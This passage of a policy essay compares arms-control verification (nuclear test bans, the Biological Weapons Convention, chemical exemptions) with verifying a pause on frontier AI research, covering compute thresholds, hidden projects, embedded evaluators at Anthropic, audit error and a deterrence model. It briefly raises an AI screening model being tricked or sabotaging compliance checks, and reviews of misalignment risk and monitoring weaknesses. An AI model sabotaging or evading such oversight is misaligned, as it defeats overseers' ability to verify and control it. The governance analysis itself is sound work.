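China still wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions. Its ambassador argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not "abandon forever" a promising technology, and that strict approval and on-site monitoring would prevent abuse. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks, describes how the exemption nearly succeeded. Iran proposed allowing a peaceful explosion if four-fifths of the members agreed. Several governments that had opposed the exemption liked this proposal because they assumed no such vote would ever pass.

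Campaigners then pointed out that the exemption could do harm even if nobody ever used it, because weapons laboratories could keep design teams working on a device with no military benefit, and a country would need research to support its application. India made the problem more obvious by proposing that any country that had already conducted a peaceful explosion should qualify, including India itself. By the end of March 1996, most delegations had turned against the exemption.

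The final text forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". To spare China embarrassment, the drafters let a future review conference consider peaceful explosions. Allowing them would require consensus at that conference and then at an amendment conference, on terms that ruled out any military benefit. The US government said in its official analysis of the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VIII*, that it knew of no way to rule out such a benefit.

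### Experiments below zero yield, and the current dispute

The treaty bans nuclear explosions but allows most other weapons research. Scientists may model warheads on computers, ignite tiny fusion pellets with lasers, and run subcritical experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They may even prepare a test site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I* explains that negotiators rejected a ban on preparations as too hard to define and too costly to verify, and that the United States wanted to remain able to resume testing. When the US Department of Energy announced a series of subcritical experiments in late 1995, Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka objected. The experiments do help keep existing arsenals usable, so the treaty does less for those who wanted to end weapons development than for those who wanted only to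 end explosions.

The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) explain in *Nuclear Testing* that voluntary national moratoria dating from the 1990s restrain the nuclear powers in the meantime. A monitoring network already operates and detected all six of North Korea's tests.

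The moratoria have come under strain. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and in February 2026 his officials accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring network, confirmed two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day but could not tell what caused them. It can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

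US officials suspect that China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate that this could make an explosion in hard rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton test would then register as 7.5 to 15 tons, well below what the network can reliably identify.

The US mission to the UN called the norm against nuclear testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" when it announced an event there in October 2026. The criticism is fair for very small explosions, since a test that barely starts a chain reaction looks much like a legal subcritical experiment. But inspectors could examine a suspicious site at short notice if the treaty were in force, and the United States is one of the nine countries keeping it from taking effect. Kommersant reported that about 250 experts were rehearsing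 such an inspection in Namibia in November.

States could agree to visits without waiting for ratification. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes a proposal by France, Britain and the United States for talks on detecting tests of any size. CNN reported that the United States had discussed reciprocal test-site visits with China, and that China had suggested visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials deny having proposed any visits.

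### Biological research without a number

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids members to develop, make or keep biological agents of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list banned agents, set limits on quantities or require governments to declare their laboratories, and it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can request consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

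A quantity limit would have been less useful for biological agents than it is for chemicals, because a test tube of bacteria can grow into a large supply within days. Inspectors would have to look mainly at equipment, records and staff.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Within two years it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian developer of vaccines and other medicines. Some of Biopreparat's institutes did make these products while secretly working for the military. The disguise was convincing because vaccine makers legitimately need dangerous microbes, large fermenters and sealed laboratories. Managers gave many employees a cover story about their own institute.

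In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992, President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

Outsiders did not learn how large the civilian side was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited several institutes in 1991 and saw far more capacity than medicine seemed to require. Their hosts maintained that the work was defensive. In 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years without giving the visitors access to Russia's military laboratories.

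The Soviet government was breaking the convention outright, so this was circumvention. A stricter clause would not have changed its intentions, but the existing clause did make the violation hard to prove, because nearly every piece of equipment could be explained as having a peaceful use.

It can also be unclear whether the clause covers defensive work. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. US officials considered this defensive. Some arms control experts thought it violated the convention, which bans such devices even for protective research, and no outside body could settle the disagreement.

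That same year the United States rejected a draft inspection system after six years of negotiations. It argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. The Soviet case partly supports the second argument, since the visitors of 1991 could not prove a violation even inside the buildings. But regular inspections and declarations would have forced the Soviet Union to account for its spare capacity every year, and would have created a record to compare with defectors' reports.

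### What separates the exemptions

| Exemption | Who grants it | Is there a number? | Can outsiders observe the purpose? | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical research (Schedule 1) | Each government, within treaty limits | One tonne per country, with lower limits for most sites | Partly, by comparing quantities with declared needs | OPCW, except at laboratories making under 100 g a year |
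| Peaceful nuclear explosions (1976 treaty) | Each of the two governments | 150 kilotons per explosion | No, so location decided | The other country |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions (1996 treaty) | Nobody, without an amendment | Zero | No | Remote monitoring now; inspectors once in force |
| Biological research | Each government | None | Rarely | Nobody |

The research exemption for chemical weapons appears to be a counterexample to the claim that research exemptions always erode a ban. It has lasted nearly thirty years, and protective research has continued under it without any known return to large-scale production.

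These cases cannot establish which feature made the difference. The exemption for chemical research has a numerical limit, declarations, equipment limits and inspectors, while the one for biological research has none of these. The law-enforcement exemption is a slightly better comparison with chemical research because both fall under the same treaty and apply to the same countries, but it lacks both a numerical limit and inspectors. The 1976 treaty had both, but it never had to restrain anyone.

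Most governments also had no reason to exceed the one-tonne limit, because by the 1990s most armed forces saw little military value in chemical weapons. Japan's whalers, by contrast, wanted more whales every year, and frontier AI companies want to keep improving their models. A limit that held for nerve agents might therefore come under far more pressure if applied to whaling or AI development.

The evidence is also biased, because successful deception looks like compliance. Anyone comparing these treaties in 1988 would have found allegations against the Soviet Union but no proof that its civilian institutes were making weapons. The chemical exemption's good record is more reliable because inspectors have been inside the declared facilities, but it is weak evidence about laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year.

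## Verifying a pause on AI research

Inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention know which facilities to visit and what to measure there, but inspectors of an AI pause would know this for only some of their tasks. They would have to establish three things, each harder than the one before: that large training runs had stopped, that exempt work was what its sponsors claimed, and that nobody was running a hidden project.

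To complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a company would need about 13,000 H100s and around 20 megawatts of electricity. That much hardware and power use is hard to hide from an inspector who can count chips or read a meter. A company might split a run into smaller jobs to stay below a compute limit, but Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this.

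Inspectors can't tell whether work is exempt by counting chips, because a safety experiment and a capabilities experiment can run on the same chips and draw the same power. They have to read the code and track how the company later uses the results. This makes them dependent on the company's records, but they know which company to ask.

Inspectors can't request records from a hidden project, and if they search and find nothing, they can't be sure that none exists. A hidden project can also make the other checks worthless, since a company might pass every audit of its declared chips while doing the forbidden work elsewhere. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still need 20 megawatts of power, so small projects are the hardest to find.

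### How small a secret project could be

Scher cites Barnett's 2025 study of the new methods behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these methods needed less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 GPUs provide, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at half speed would finish that much computation in a day and a half, and they cost around $250,000 in 2025.

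The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets thresholds of 16 linked H100s and 10²² FLOP, so about half of these methods would have fallen below them. The treaty also restricts research, but Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of this size.

Small experiments are not enough to reach the frontier, though. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and the benefit of several of the most important methods depends on scale. A secret group would eventually want a big cluster to test its discoveries or profit from them, and inspectors would watch most of those clusters.

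The group would also need skilled people. Estimates of how many people could do such research range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. If governments made the research a crime, he expects effort to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in training efficiency would take ten years instead of one, and a capability that now needs ten times the legal limit would fit within that limit after about 21 years instead of two.

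Automated research weakens both constraints. Once AI models can do the research, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any experts. Running the model takes extra chips, but relatively few. People can copy AI models easily, and the threat of prison does not deter a model. But inspectors could monitor an AI model's work far more closely than a person's, because doing so raises fewer legal and moral objections.

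### Scher's 28 mechanisms

| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples | A precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers; international search warrants; interviews with researchers | The US securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of research code; resident auditors; registered research plans | US nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 |
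| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods; scanning AI models' work for forbidden research | Cloud companies offer tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of models that can automate research; securing algorithms | US law classifies nuclear weapon designs by default |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding covert projects. Whistleblowing works better against large projects. If each member of a 50-person team independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If AI models replaced all but five people, the chance would drop to 23%. Members of a real team influence and watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. The Soviet Union, for example, hid the size of its biological weapons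 work at Biopreparat for about fifteen years, until the director of one of the institutes defected.

For whistleblowers, Scher suggests rewards, anonymous channels, and asylum that also covers their families. For search warrants, he suggests an international judge accepted by the host country. The Chemical Weapons Convention has long given its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site, but none has ever used it. A power to search may therefore achieve little if governments find it too provocative to use.

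Scher favours automated checks for declared organisations. An AI model could screen all of a company's research code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see the rest. Someone would have to confirm that the screening took place every time, that nobody had tricked the model, and that the model was not sabotaging the checks. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way, though this would do little against a skilled and determined violator.

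Scher also sees particular value in checking whether training runs on declared chips use methods unknown when the pause began. A new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, perhaps on chips the inspectors had never seen. This check would make the results of secret research much harder to use on the largest clusters, though it would not locate the laboratory responsible.

Governments could introduce whistleblower rewards, interviews and signed statements soon. Most methods of verifying what chips are doing still need substantial research, so a pause that began in 2027 might have to start with the simpler methods.

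### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this material and publish their conclusions.

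METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with less access. In May 2026, it found that the company's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026).

In October, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied only on the private version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples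 found only in the private version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer who can read a company's private document can find weaknesses in its argument and notice when the public version gives too favourable an impression. But Jurkovic and colleagues could not independently learn about any incident Anthropic had left out. If a company under a pause reported that it had stopped its large training runs, a reviewer in the same position could judge only whether the report was consistent.

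METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted nothing from this October review. METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public could therefore check less of METR's reasoning than in the October review.

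Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the company. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A pause would make part of the evaluators' job easier, because a claim such as "we have trained nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP" is precise enough to prove false.

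Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

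METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite its ties to the company. The evaluators' lack of authority is a more serious problem for a pause, because a company that intended to break the rules could first end their access. A bank cannot do this to its supervisors. A law could give AI evaluators the same protection by treating a refusal of access as a violation.

### Auditing compute disclosures

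Six evaluators cannot follow every experiment at a frontier company, so they need records that show where to look. The compute disclosures that Dean and Larsen designed would supply these records. A company would log and classify every job, publish the totals, have an outside auditor verify them, and publish any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The log would also link each research job to any AI agent that started it and to any further jobs it started. The company would make these disclosures where misreporting is penalized, at first in the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and later, ideally, in its financial disclosures.

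Lifland divides the auditor's work into two parts: confirming that the compute the auditor can see is allocated as the company claims, and confirming that the company has no other compute. The sampled project descriptions and the links between jobs help with the first. For the second, an auditor could compare the log with purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills.

Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to defeat it. They worry most about compute left outside the audit and capabilities work recorded in the wrong category. Both can happen without deliberate deception, for instance if managers under pressure interpret the categories generously. Executives could also lie, or employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could hold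 the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure of this kind. They published quickly because of the urgency and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

### What a 6% error means for a 20% cap

The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company has compute equal to a million H100s and reports that it uses 20% of this, or 200,000, for capabilities research.

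If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, the company could be using as many as 260,000 H100s for capabilities research, or 26% of its total, which is 30% more than the cap allows. At that level, under the assumptions in Gan's model of compute allocation, the cap would delay the most advanced AI by 3.9 months instead of 5.5. A government could allow for the error by capping the reported share at 14%, which would keep the real share at or below 20%.

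If the error is instead 6% of the reported capabilities compute, it is only 12,000 H100s. The real share could then be 21.2%, and the delay would be 5.2 months.

An error of 6% of total compute might be acceptable for a cap of 20%, but it would be far too large for a cap of 5%, since the real share could be more than double the limit. An audit with that error would also be useless for enforcing a ban on large training runs, because the 60,000 H100s it might miss could complete a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, roughly 150 times the limit in the draft treaty. To enforce such a ban, auditors would need to account for nearly every large cluster, however accurate their estimates of each share of compute were.

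### How long an agreement can last

Monitoring helps only if the other side still has time to respond after discovering a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader, which close about 10.6% of the gap each month. If only the leader stopped, the follower would take twelve months to catch up rather than six, because it would have less to copy as the gap narrowed.

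When both countries pause, the visible gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a secret programme that began a year into the pause would start with four times the compute of one that began on the first day, and therefore twice the research speed. It would reach the leader's frozen level in 8.6 months instead of 12, and a programme that began after two years would need only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a secret programme and respond.

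Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. In his main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds 3.2. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. A country gains nothing by cheating if

(1 − *p*) × 3.2 + *p* × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

where *p* is the probability of discovery in time. So *p* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If inspectors make *m* discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* = 0.383.

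Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, where *m* is the number of discoveries a month. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country would pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window lasts at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The window falls below this length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

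| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never can |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never can |

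Safety research extends the agreement by making cooperation less dangerous. In Gan's illustration, matching the leader's safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to spend more on monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. The benefit disappears only if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. A safety exemption could therefore help keep a pause in place if it is verified well, but would erode the pause if it is verified poorly.

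Cheaper monitoring has a larger effect because the countries can afford more of it. At half the cost, an agreement could also begin between a leader and a follower with equal compute, which is impossible at the original cost.

The exact months depend heavily on values that Gan chose for illustration. He also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen level is decisive in itself, although in his scenario the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced AI first. If racing carries a 75% to 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring would deter a secret advance. On those assumptions, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At a 25% risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

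The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. A country with more chips needs less time to break out, so an agreement would last longer if it also slowed the growth of compute. Deterrence is also weaker than prevention, since at a 32% chance of discovery about two-thirds of attempted secret advances would succeed.

### Privacy, trade secrets and state power

Several of Scher's mechanisms are intrusive. Researchers might have to work on monitored computers in secure rooms, leave their phones outside, and take lie-detector tests of doubtful reliability. Scanning AI models' work for forbidden research could affect everyone who uses AI, because it would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant chips.

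Scher would have software do the scanning and pass only suspected violations to people. But suppose people have a billion conversations with AI models a day, one in a million of them involves forbidden research, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Even if the software caught every violation, reviewers would receive about a million false alarms a day along with a thousand real violations. Restricting the scans to large research workloads would protect most users but miss small projects.

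Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, since an inspector might work for a rival government or later join a competitor. The disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose contain percentages and short descriptions of sampled projects, so they would reveal less than open access to code. Governments have a similar fear about military secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because the transparency needed to verify them can threaten a country's security. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, so his dates don't account for this risk. If fear of espionage doubled the burden of monitoring for either government in his main example, the two would never reach an agreement.

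Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could harm research that the pause allows by applying the rules badly. An international judge and a rule that lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews would help protect one country from another's inspectors, but neither would do much to protect citizens from their own government. Citizens would need courts that can refuse a search, public rules on who may see the data, and an end date for the surveillance powers.

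A government could begin with whistleblower protection, audits of declared companies and monitoring of large clusters, which involve relatively few people, but it would have to accept missing some small projects. Missing them will become more dangerous as AI models get better at research, and the pressure to monitor ordinary computers will grow.

Scher would first try to prevent the development of models that can automate research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. By late 2026 AI companies were already using such models, so a new pause would also have to keep existing ones from spreading. Scher thinks the companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.
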